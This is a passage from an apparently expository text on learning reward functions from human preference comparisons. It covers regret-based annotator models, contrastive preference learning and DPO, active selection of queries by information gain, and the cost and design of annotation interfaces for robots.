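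In theory, answers based on regret would also be more useful than answers based on partial return, if people could give them. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret determine the set of best policies, even if the annotator never makes a mistake and the learner doesn't know how much she discounts the future. Answers based on partial return don't guarantee this. In the earlier example of pulling out to pass the cyclist, errorless rankings of the outcomes couldn't show whether a clean pass was worth 1.5 or 3. An annotator who judged by regret would prefer waiting in the first case and pulling out in the second, whatever the outcome in the clip. But she could do so only if she knew the odds and had already worked out the right decision, so the extra information is only as good as her planning.

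Researchers can also influence which judgement people give. In the delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed groups of about 40 people each clip's partial return or regret, and their answers moved towards the displayed score. Teaching groups of ten to calculate one of the scores had a similar effect. Changing only the question had less effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return, while the question about decision-making again had no significant effect.

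Even without such help, people leaned towards regret. The researchers used the delivery game to train one group in regret and another in partial return, then tested both groups and an untrained group in a new game. Regret fitted the untrained group's answers better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it. Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because calculating it was tiring, so people may be better at judging regret by intuition than by arithmetic.

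### When the learner mistakes advantage for reward

A neural reward model can give a low reward to a car that is heading for the wall, and the annotator's answers would then make sense as a comparison of partial returns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the answers follow regret, the per-step score that best explains them is the advantage. A learning method that assumes partial return fits this score and trains a policy on it as if it were a reward.

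If the advantage estimate is perfect, mistaking it for the reward doesn't change which policies are best, whatever the discount factor. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total is therefore 0, and the machine can reach it only by choosing a best action at every step.

Using the estimated advantage as the reward can even make training easier, because the car loses points when it should have braked rather than at the later impact. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm improved faster when trained on the estimated advantage than on the true reward. The estimate was based on 100,000 error-free synthetic answers, far more than people would normally give.

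Advantage estimates contain errors, and comparing clips of equal length can't detect a constant added to every estimate. The best action in some states might therefore get +0.1 instead of 0. If the estimates are used as rewards, a robot that can gain points by moving in a circle never finishes the task. If every lap loses points, the robot scores higher by ending the run, even when it should keep going. Knox and colleagues predicted that the highest total around any such loop would determine whether using the estimates as rewards did better or worse than choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, the two approaches performed differently in 75, and 73 of those matched the prediction.

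Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each run ties the scores to a fixed point, which reduces the bias towards or against ending a run but doesn't remove it. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem and makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. The analysis helps explain why methods based on partial return work as often as they do, even if people don't judge that way. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that it is safe to assume people judge by partial return, since the bias is arbitrary. They also suggest that the reward models used to train chatbots are better understood as estimates of advantage, since developers use them to choose each reply without adding up rewards over the conversation.

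### What annotators believe the machine can do

Regret compares a clip with the best possible behaviour, which the machine may never achieve. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. An annotator who imagines perfect driving prefers the cliff road. A car trained on her preference could drive off the cliff if it still steers imprecisely.

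Their *belief-based* model keeps the formula for regret but replaces the best policy with the one that the annotator expects the machine to follow. If she expects the best policy, the model reduces to ordinary regret. They also bound how much a wrong belief can harm the trained policy. Suppose she misjudges the long-term return of one action by δ, compared with the belief that would lead to the best policy training can produce. The trained policy then loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in return, where γ is the discount factor, or 10δ if γ is 0.9. The proof assumes that she compares single steps without error and that the policy has a separate entry for every state, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

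Results from a simulation on a small grid with cliffs are more mixed than the cliff road example. The machine took random actions at a fixed rate, and a scripted teacher answered based on its assumption about that rate. In three of the four settings, returns were highest when the assumption was correct. When half the actions were random, a teacher that assumed perfect control led to a return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for a correct assumption. When control was perfect, a teacher that assumed 30% random actions lowered the return from 7.92 to 1.71, so underestimating the machine's control reduced the return far more here than overestimating it did.

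Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect people's answers, using videos from the driving simulator CARLA. One group first watched a car obey traffic laws, avoid obstacles and overtake a slower car. Another watched a car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, and both were legal. People who had watched the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than people who had watched the successful overtaking (p = 0.015).

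The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis covered 46 people per group, using only answers they gave with extremely high confidence. A crash video might also make danger more vivid without changing what people think of the car. The researchers partly address this by showing that people who watched the crashes wrote comments that GPT-4 scored as more negative about the car's skills. They recommend showing annotators representative recordings of the current policy before asking for comparisons. Hand-picked successes would also shift the answers, but misleadingly.

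### Annotators who want different things

Two annotators may disagree about an overtaking manoeuvre because one doubts the car's skill, or because one is more willing to take risks. Recordings of the car could settle the doubt about its skill, but they wouldn't change how much risk each person accepts. People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues which found that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it certain norms.

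Some research on "diverse" annotators varies how they answer but not what they value. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on answers from 100 scripted annotators who varied in their error rates, their short-sightedness and how readily they called a tie. All 100 used the same true reward function, so there was one correct reward to recover. The method combines several reward models, giving more weight to those with higher confidence about a given state and action. This can reduce the effect of unreliable answers, but it provides no way to decide whose wishes should count when annotators want different things.

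Pooling answers from people with different values can produce a reward that doesn't match their average preference. Suppose 60% of annotators value squeezing past a cyclist 3 points above waiting, and 40% value it 10 points below. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses squeezing past 95% of the time and the second almost never, so about 57% of all answers favour it. A single reward model fitted to those answers scores squeezing past log(0.57 / 0.43), or about 0.3 points, above waiting. But the average difference across annotators is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2 points, which favours waiting.

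The pooled answers understate the strong objection because an annotator can do no more than reject an option every time. The conflict also can't be seen in the learned reward, since a single annotator who could hardly decide would produce the same lead of 0.3. A policy that maximises this reward squeezes past every time rather than in 57% of cases.

Averaging annotators' scores is difficult because the scale of each person's reward is uncertain, so 10 points for one annotator may not mean as much as 10 points for another. Developers can fit a separate reward for each person, which requires more answers from everyone, or use rankings to separate groups, as Myers and colleagues proposed. A separate reward makes sense for an exoskeleton, because the wearer feels most of the consequences. It is less satisfactory for a car, because the owner's preferences also affect other road users, such as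 cyclists who may want more room than the owner likes to leave when passing.

### Training a policy without a reward model

If people judge by regret, their answers already contain information about which actions are best, so the learner can skip learning a reward function. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derive a method called CPL that trains the policy directly on comparisons.

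1. They start from *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns reward and also a bonus for randomness. It maximises the average of Σ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − α log π(aₜ | sₜ)], where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and α sets the size of the bonus.
2. A known result is that the best policy then satisfies π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α). Taking logarithms gives A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s). (The advantage here includes the bonus for randomness.)
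3. They replace the advantage in the regret model with α log π. A clip's score becomes S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is high if the policy would probably have taken the same actions.

If S⁺ is the score of the preferred clip and S⁻ the score of the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log [exp(S⁺) / (exp(S⁺) + exp(S⁻))]

When α and γ are both 1, exp(S) is the product of the probabilities the policy gives to the actions in the clip. Suppose each clip has two steps, and the policy gives the actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 in the preferred clip and 0.6 and 0.5 in the rejected clip. The products are 0.20 and 0.30, so the predicted probability of the annotator's answer is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.4, and the loss is 0.92. If training raises the product for the preferred clip to 0.30 and lowers the product for the rejected clip to 0.20, the loss falls to 0.51.

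The undetermined constant also disappears, because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must sum to 1. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method recovers the best policy if it is given unlimited answers and those answers follow the regret model.

With limited data, many policies have the same loss. For example, lowering the total log-probability of both clips by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the policy can shift probability to actions that appear in no clip. To discourage this, the researchers multiply S⁻ by a number between 0 and 1, which lowers the loss for policies that stay close to the recorded actions. They also usually pretrain the policy to imitate the clips. The method still needs the annotator's discount factor, which she would find hard to state.

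### Direct preference optimisation as the one-step case

Many developers train language models with a related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. In DPO, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer, which counts as a single step. Both answers in a comparison start from the same prompt. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method under these conditions.

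DPO also includes a *reference policy*, usually the model before preference training. In place of the bonus for randomness, the objective has a penalty for moving away from this policy. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, the best policy is then

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / α) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

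r(x, y) = α log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α log Z(x)

The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. With y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log logistic( α log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − α log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the reference policy, and the rejected answer less likely. Partial return and regret lead to the same loss here because both answers share a starting point and nothing follows them. Robot clips usually start and end in different states, so a derivation from partial return would leave differences in state value that don't cancel. CPL can handle longer clips because regret already accounts for these differences. The reference policy is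 also useful in robotics, for example when fine-tuning a vision-language-action model that should keep its existing skills.

Engineers who skip the reward model have no separate reward function for scoring new trajectories or training another policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well policies trained this way perform in unfamiliar situations compared with policies trained on an explicit reward.

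### Results on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and sorts objects into bins. They trained policies to a success rate of about 50%, recorded 2,500 runs of each policy and cut out segments of 64 steps. A program compared the segments by regret, which it estimated from a fully successful policy. They compared CPL mainly with P-IQL, which learned a reward function from the same segment comparisons and trained a policy on it.

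With 10,000 comparisons of 20,000 segments, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks when the policies received exact state information. With camera images, CPL and P-IQL were about equal. When the program compared every pair in a smaller set of segments, CPL beat P-IQL on four of the six image tasks and tied on another. Training from images took 10.2 hours and 2.1 million parameters with CPL, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters with P-IQL.

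The densest labels require comparing every pair among 2,500 segments, which is more than three million comparisons and more than any team of people could supply. The labels also followed regret exactly as CPL assumes. Hejna and colleagues argue that this match shouldn't have disadvantaged P-IQL, because an accurate advantage works well as a reward.

They also used human answers for two simulated walking robots, with 100 comparisons for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset. The table gives benchmark scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer, from earlier work by Kim and colleagues, learns a reward with a transformer network.

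| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. Because CPL had too few human answers to learn from, the researchers first trained a separate model to predict the annotator's choice between two whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. They suspect that CPL did badly on the Walker replay data because a single annotator followed rules planned in advance, which may not have matched regret.

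## Choosing which trajectories to compare

The tests on walking robots had only a few hundred human answers, a common shortage in robotics. Researchers can learn more from each answer by having a program choose which pairs of trajectories to show. This method, called *active learning*, requires a way to estimate how useful an answer will be before anyone gives it.

### How much one answer can reveal

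If an annotator picks the first of two trajectories with probability p, the uncertainty about her answer, or *entropy*, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit is the bit. The entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when p is 90%, and 0 when the answer is certain. An answer can't remove more uncertainty than there was, so a choice between two trajectories reveals at most one bit. (A spoken remark such as "too close to the cyclist" could reveal more.)

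An answer gives a full bit of information only if the learner considers both answers equally likely beforehand and the annotator has no doubt. Random pairs rarely come close to this. If one car passes the cyclist cleanly and the other ends up in a ditch, nearly every plausible reward function predicts the same answer, so the learner gains little from asking. The annotator's choice is close to random when both cars pass at almost the same speed and distance.

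Suppose the learner has two equally likely hypotheses: the annotator mostly values leaving room for the cyclist, or she mostly values speed. The table gives the probability that she picks the first trajectory under each hypothesis, and two measures of how useful her answer would be.

| Pair | If she values room | If she values speed | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical passes | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
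| A wide, slow pass and a close, fast one | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| A clean pass and one that clips the kerb | 90% | 80% | 0.26 | 0.01 bits |

For the wide and close passes, the learner gives each answer a 50% probability on average, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty about which one the annotator will choose. Under either hypothesis, she gives the unexpected answer 10% of the time, which accounts for 0.47 bits of that uncertainty. The remaining 0.53 bits are the information the learner can expect to gain about her reward function.

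Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely reward functions takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. This requires at least 10 perfect answers, each halving the number of candidates, or about 19 answers at 0.53 bits each. It would take about 700 answers to pairs like the one in the last row. The figure of 19 is optimistic because the program has to keep finding pairs that split the remaining candidates evenly. For example, with only two hypotheses, one answer about the wide and close passes shifts the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, so a second pair of the same kind yields only 0.21 bits.

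### Volume removal and its flaw

The 2017 driving experiments by Sadigh and colleagues chose pairs by *volume removal*. The program keeps a large sample of candidate reward functions and a plausibility for each. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's plausibility by the probability that the candidate gave to that answer. The total plausibility shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. Before showing a pair, the program can calculate the expected loss:

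volume removed = 1 − P₁² − P₂²

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two answers, averaged over all candidates. Bıyık and Sadigh use a more cautious version, which maximises the smaller of the losses that the two answers would cause. Both versions are highest when P₁ and P₂ are both ½.

However, volume removal depends only on the average prediction, so it can give the same score to a pair on which the candidates sharply disagree and a pair on which they all give each answer a 50% chance, as the first two rows of the table show. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that two identical trajectories are always an optimal query under this rule, although the answer reveals nothing. The paper argues that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best pair tends to get stuck before it finds a pair of identical trajectories.

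Volume removal can still choose trajectories that are too similar to compare. In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. Volume removal would compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half of the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

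### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues propose to maximise *information gain* instead:

information gain = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

Both averages are over the candidate reward functions. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the annotator's reward function, because the annotator may be unsure herself. For two identical trajectories both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is 0, the lowest possible value. The formula therefore favours questions that the learner can't predict but the annotator can answer confidently. It takes about as much computation as volume removal.

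Either way, the program plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable. But if the program chooses from a finite set of pairs and sampling errors are negligible, three times as many questions chosen this way are guaranteed to yield at least 95% as much information as the best possible sequence.

The formula judges how easy a question is using only the Bradley–Terry model, in which a choice is easy if the two returns are far apart. A person may still struggle to compare two long clips that differ in six ways at once. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the quality of its model of the annotator.

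### Tests in simulation and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving near another car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past obstacles with a Fetch robot arm. For each task they generated 500,000 pairs from random actions and drew 100 sets of reward weights for scripted teachers. On all four tasks, information gain needed fewer questions to bring the learned weights close to the true ones.

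The scripted teachers, which made random errors, also gave fewer wrong answers when questions were chosen by information gain rather than volume removal, especially early on. Information gain was only slightly better than choosing pairs at random, so most of the improvement in reliability comes from avoiding the hard questions that volume removal selects.

In the user study, 15 people judged the simulated driving and tossing, and 12 judged a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the task's features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. After every question, they rated its ease on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two trajectories apart.

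Participants found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart. At the end, participants in those two tasks compared trajectories optimised for the reward each method had learned, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

This is good evidence that information gain works better than volume removal when people answer the questions, as well as when scripted teachers do. It doesn't show how much either rule improves on random selection, because nobody in the study answered randomly chosen questions. The study also couldn't count wrong answers, since the participants' true rewards were unknown. The direct evidence on errors comes from scripted teachers that answered according to the same choice model the selection formula assumes.

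### "About equal" and when to stop

An annotator who can't see a difference has to guess unless the program lets her say so. *Asking Easy Questions* adds an "about equal" answer, with a parameter δ for the smallest difference she notices:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(1 beats 2) × P(2 beats 1)

If δ is 1 and the returns are equal, she says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each trajectory 27% of the time. If the returns differ by 3, she says "about equal" 10% of the time. Setting δ to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model again.

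In the simulations, the extra option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, even when the program wasn't given δ. Part of the benefit came from using the ties as data, since the program learned more slowly on three of the four tasks when it discarded them. The user study didn't include this option, so it didn't test the effect on real annotators.

Information gain also provides a stopping rule. The developer sets a threshold in bits for each question, and the program stops when no remaining question is expected to yield more information than its threshold. Stopping is then optimal because, on average, earlier answers can only reduce the information a later one adds, so a question that isn't worth asking now won't become worth asking after further questions.

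Setting the cost is the hard part. Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on 100 scripted teachers so that the questions ended roughly when the learned weights stopped improving. With 100 new teachers, the rule ended the questions close to the best point on every task. With real annotators, there are no true weights to tune on, so a developer has to decide how many bits a minute of an annotator's time is worth.

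Some information about the reward also has no practical use. If every remaining candidate tells the car to wait behind the cyclist, learning which one is correct won't change what the car does. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, therefore estimate how much an answer would improve the robot's next decision:

value of a question = expected return of the best action after the answer − expected return of the best action now

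The robot asks for a comparison of two possible actions only if this value exceeds a threshold. In a simulated highway task with a scripted teacher, the method scored higher than asking at random or asking whenever the robot was uncertain, and it used fewer questions on average. This threshold also has to be chosen, and Myers and colleagues adjusted it until the robot asked about as often as they wanted.

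### Asking in batches

Choosing each question separately can leave the annotator waiting after each answer while the program updates its candidates and searches for the next pair. In Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024), *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, this took an average of 36 seconds per question for simulated driving and 146 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. Choosing ten questions at once reduced the time to about three seconds per question. Several people can also answer a batch in parallel if they have the same preferences.

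The price is that the second question in a batch can't take account of the answer to the first. A program that simply takes the ten most informative pairs will often choose ten versions of the same question. Finding the best batch exactly is out of reach, since there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 pairs from 200. *Successive elimination* is a quick approximation:

1. Keep the 200 pairs with the highest information gain.
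2. Find the two most similar pairs, judged by how the features of their trajectories differ.
3. Remove the less informative of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until ten pairs are left.

The 2024 paper adds a method based on a *determinantal point process*, a probability distribution that favours batches of informative, dissimilar questions. For two equally informative questions with similarity S, the standard form makes the probability of choosing the pair proportional to 1 − S². This is 0.19 if S is 0.9 and 0.99 if S is 0.1, so the dissimilar pair is about five times as likely to be chosen. The program builds a batch by adding whichever question increases the probability most.

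Bıyık and colleagues tested the batch methods on five simulated tasks with 100 error-free scripted teachers. The determinantal method learned fastest on four tasks, and successive elimination learned fastest on the fifth. Taking the ten most informative pairs generally performed worst. The determinantal method also learned more than random questioning in the same computing time, because many random questions were redundant.

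The time savings are somewhat exaggerated because the batch methods picked from a list of pairs generated in advance, while the method that chose one question at a time searched all possible trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues concede this bias but argue that updating the candidates after every answer would be slow even with a ready-made list. The search also failed on two tasks, where choosing questions one at a time gave poor results.

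### The driving and tossing studies

Bıyık and Sadigh used batches of ten questions in the driving experiment where about 70 answers were enough for sensible steering. The same ten people, none of whom had used the simulators before, also answered 150 questions about tossing. The program chose the questions by successive elimination and scored them by volume removal, because the study predates the work on information gain.

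For driving, the researchers told participants to aim for safety and efficiency. For tossing, participants could choose either of two baskets, and their preferences differed noticeably. Some aimed for the far basket but preferred the near one to a miss. Three preferred the near basket. Others wanted the far basket so much that they preferred overshooting it to landing in the near one, since overshooting was at least an attempt at the far one. The learned weights reflected these differences after 150 answers, and about 100 were enough for reasonable throws. The weights stayed uncertain for people who didn't know how to judge an object that landed between the baskets.

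The figures of 70 and 100 are the researchers' impressions from watching the optimised behaviour, not precise thresholds. No comparison group answered random questions, which might also have been enough for such simple tasks. The studies do show that a person can teach a simulated car or throwing arm in one sitting if someone has already reduced the task to four well-chosen features.

### Neural reward models

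Calculating information gain requires a sample of reward functions that fit the answers so far. Getting one is manageable when the reward function has four weights, but harder when it is a neural network with thousands. Gaussian processes are a compromise, although Bıyık and colleagues combined them with chosen questions on a mini-golf task that had only two features.

When the reward is a neural network, the usual substitute for information gain is to choose pairs of trajectories on which an ensemble of networks disagrees. This did worse than random choice on some of the tasks tested by Christiano and colleagues, possibly because disagreement doesn't always mean the answer will be informative. If the program compares only which trajectory each network ranks higher, predictions of 51% and 49% that the first will be preferred count as complete disagreement, even though the information gain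 for such a pair is about 0.0003 bits.

Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested whether information gain does better. They used 12 datasets of simulated walking, maze navigation and a robot hand twirling a pen. A scripted teacher answered 8 initial questions and then 60 more, getting roughly 5–15% wrong. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units, and the researchers tried five ways of representing uncertainty about their weights. The table compares chosen questions with random ones, scored by how well the model predicted held-out answers over the course of learning.

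| How the program represents uncertainty | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best-fitting weights) | +0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Kalman filter (running estimate of 200 combinations of weights) | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

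Choosing questions by information gain clearly helped the ensemble but barely helped the Kalman filter, Zhou and Bıyık's own method, which predicted answers better than the ensemble. By their figures, the filter with random questions scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble with chosen ones. At least on these tasks, using a better learner could make up for choosing questions at random.

The other selection rules did worse. For the two most accurate methods, the Kalman filter and last-layer sampling, neither disagreement nor the entropy of the average prediction beat random choice. The entropy rule has the same flaw as volume removal, because identical trajectories get the highest score. Policies trained on the rewards from all five methods performed about equally well, even though some methods predicted more accurately than others.

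In work on language models, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025, *Reviving The Classics*) calculate the expected information of a comparison using only the last layer of the reward network, which takes far less computation than using the whole network. They report better results than with other selection methods, and recommend comparing varied answers whose rewards differ by a moderate amount. This fits the earlier examples, where near-ties and comparisons with an obvious winner both yielded little information.

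When Zhou and Bıyık replaced the scripted teacher with existing answers from crowdworkers, no reward model predicted the answers well, and no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones. This test is more realistic than the scripted ones, although the program could choose only among pairs that people had already judged. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a method designed for one person can't represent, but carelessness could have had a similar effect.

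The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that the approximations behind active learning haven't been fully studied for deep networks. It also describes methods that choose the annotator along with the pair of trajectories, because how informative a comparison is can depend on who makes it.

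## What annotation costs

Choosing better questions reduces the number of answers a robot needs, but the bill also depends on the price of each answer. Comparing two short clips from a simulator can cost less than a cent. Comparing two full attempts at a real task takes a few minutes of robot time as well as someone's attention. The work has six parts:

- **Producing the trajectories.** A real robot takes as long as the task takes. Someone then has to put the objects back, stand by in case of accidents and replace worn parts.
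- **Watching them.** Every comparison involves at least two trajectories.
- **Deciding.** This is quick if one robot drops the cup, and slow if both deliver it in different ways.
- **Training annotators.** They need instructions, examples and some practice before their answers settle down.
- **Checking quality.** Repeated questions and expert answers cost time but add few or no new comparisons.
- **Repeating the work** when the task, the robot or its policy changes.

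### How long a comparison takes

The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips of 1 to 2 seconds each. At that pace, 5,000 answers take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents each. Training an Atari policy took about a day on a rented machine and cost about $25. Since labor and computing cost roughly the same, the researchers concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for a simulator, where no robot had to be reset, but the $36 doesn't include recruiting people, writing instructions or checking answers.

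Longer videos take more time to compare. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare complete trajectories of a simulated robot arm moving a can from one table to another, each up to about 8 seconds long. The times in the table are averages per pair and exclude loading. FARPLS is also the name of the researchers' interface, which shows extra information alongside the videos.

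| Study | What people compared | Seconds per pair | Pairs per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of 1–2 seconds | 3–5 | 720–1,200 |
| Lyu and colleagues, plain interface | Whole trajectories | 12 | 307 |
| Lyu and colleagues, FARPLS | Whole trajectories | 16 | 221 |

Each session in the 2024 study lasted 90 to 120 minutes, but answering took only 23 minutes with the plain interface and 31 with FARPLS. Instructions, loading, a questionnaire and an interview took up the rest. A commercial project could skip the interview but would still have to pay people while they learned the task.

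Watching two trajectories takes up much of the time an annotator spends on a comparison. Bıyık reports that learning from spoken or written remarks was almost twice as fast in elapsed time as learning from comparisons, partly because the person had to watch only one trajectory.

### What short clips save and what they leave out

Before 2017, Akrour's group asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

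Shortening clips saves time only up to a point. Annotators needed a moment to work out what they were looking at, however short the clip was. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

Short clips also leave out context. The policy trained on human answers for the Atari game Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In a preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues, all 12 participants named either safety or efficiency as their most important criterion for the robot arm. They judged efficiency partly by total time and path length. A two-second clip shows neither of these, nor whether the can ends up in the bin.

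### A budget for a thousand comparisons

Suppose a robot takes 60 seconds to clear a table, and the developer wants 1,000 comparisons of complete attempts. If every comparison uses two new attempts, the robot has to clear the table 2,000 times, which takes 33 hours, not counting resets. Watching the videos one at a time takes another 33 hours, or 17 if the annotator can follow two videos side by side. At the 2017 minimum wage, 33 hours of viewing cost about $240.

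The developer can save robot time by reusing rollouts, since 46 of them form 1,035 different pairs, or by cutting each rollout into 30 two-second clips, so that 67 rollouts provide the 2,000 clips needed. The table's figure of 30 seconds per reset is a guess, since the 2017 and 2024 studies both used simulated robots.

| | New rollouts for every pair | 46 rollouts, reused | Two-second clips |
|---|---|---|---|
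| Rollouts needed | 2,000 | 46 | 67 |
| Robot running time | 33 hours | 46 minutes | 67 minutes |
| Resets | 17 hours | 23 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Watching and judging | 33 hours or more | 33 hours or more | 50–83 minutes |

Reusing rollouts saves almost all of the robot time but none of the viewing time, and it makes the answers less informative. A consistent ordering of 46 rollouts contains at most 192 bits, however many pairs the annotator compares, so about 200 well-chosen comparisons could determine the ordering. The other 800 would mainly help catch mistakes.

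Short clips keep both costs low if the annotator can judge the task from two seconds of footage. To train a robot to clear a table, a developer might use short clips to teach smooth movement and fewer full rollouts to teach what counts as a cleared table. The developer also has to keep some of the budget for clips of later, better policies.

### An interface for comparing robot trajectories

The preliminary study by Lyu and colleagues also shows why people give poor answers. The 12 participants each compared 36 pairs, which took 15 minutes on average. One decided that the robot must never knock a can over, because it wouldn't be able to pick the can up afterwards. He changed his priorities after seeing it push a can over and then grab it. Another missed a minor collision between the can and the table. Several were bored, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many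 pairs were left.

FARPLS was designed to deal with these problems:

1. It groups trajectories by features such as collisions, speed and smoothness. Early questions cover different groups, so that annotators see the range of behaviour before they settle on their criteria.
2. Buttons replay important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can.
3. A chart shows how each trajectory's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the dataset.
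4. After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the program repeats an earlier pair. It praises the annotator if the two answers match and suggests a break if they don't.

The main study randomly assigned 42 people to FARPLS or to a plain interface with two videos and a progress bar. Each person compared 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones. People using FARPLS gave the same answer to 89% of the repeated pairs, compared with 79% for the plain interface (p = 0.005), but took 39% longer. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how mentally challenging the work was at 3.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for the plain interface, a difference that wasn't significant. They also found the work less boring (4.2 against 5.0).

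The gain in consistency is substantial, but the study can't show which feature caused it because the FARPLS group used all of them together. The messages may also have taught people to watch for repeated pairs and remember their earlier answers. Consistent answers can still be wrong, for example when a person misses the same collision twice. The study measured consistency, time and opinions, but not whether the answers trained a better robot.

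An interface that highlights certain features can also change what people want. Someone who had never thought about how far the can is from the edge of the table may start to care once there is a button for it. This is helpful if she would have cared anyway if she had noticed the distance herself.

### Fatigue, inconsistency and ties

A rate of agreement with oneself can be turned into a rough error rate. Suppose an annotator has a stable preference for every pair but picks the wrong option with probability e, independently each time. Her two answers match if both are right or both are wrong, so

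consistency = (1 − e)² + e²

A consistency of 79% then means an error rate of about 12%, and 89% means about 6%. By comparison, the allowance for random answers in the 2017 algorithm amounts to an error rate of 5% on obvious pairs. (If people remember their earlier answers, their true error rates are higher than this calculation suggests.)

Both groups of annotators were about equally confident, although one was clearly less consistent, so asking annotators how sure they are doesn't reliably identify inconsistent answers. People also answered faster as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to growing familiarity with the task, but tired people who want to finish would also speed up.

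Annotators are sometimes inconsistent because they guess when two clips look equal, which a "tie" button avoids. They may also want to skip a pair because neither clip contains anything worth rewarding. The learner gets nothing from a skipped pair, even though the annotator was paid to watch it.

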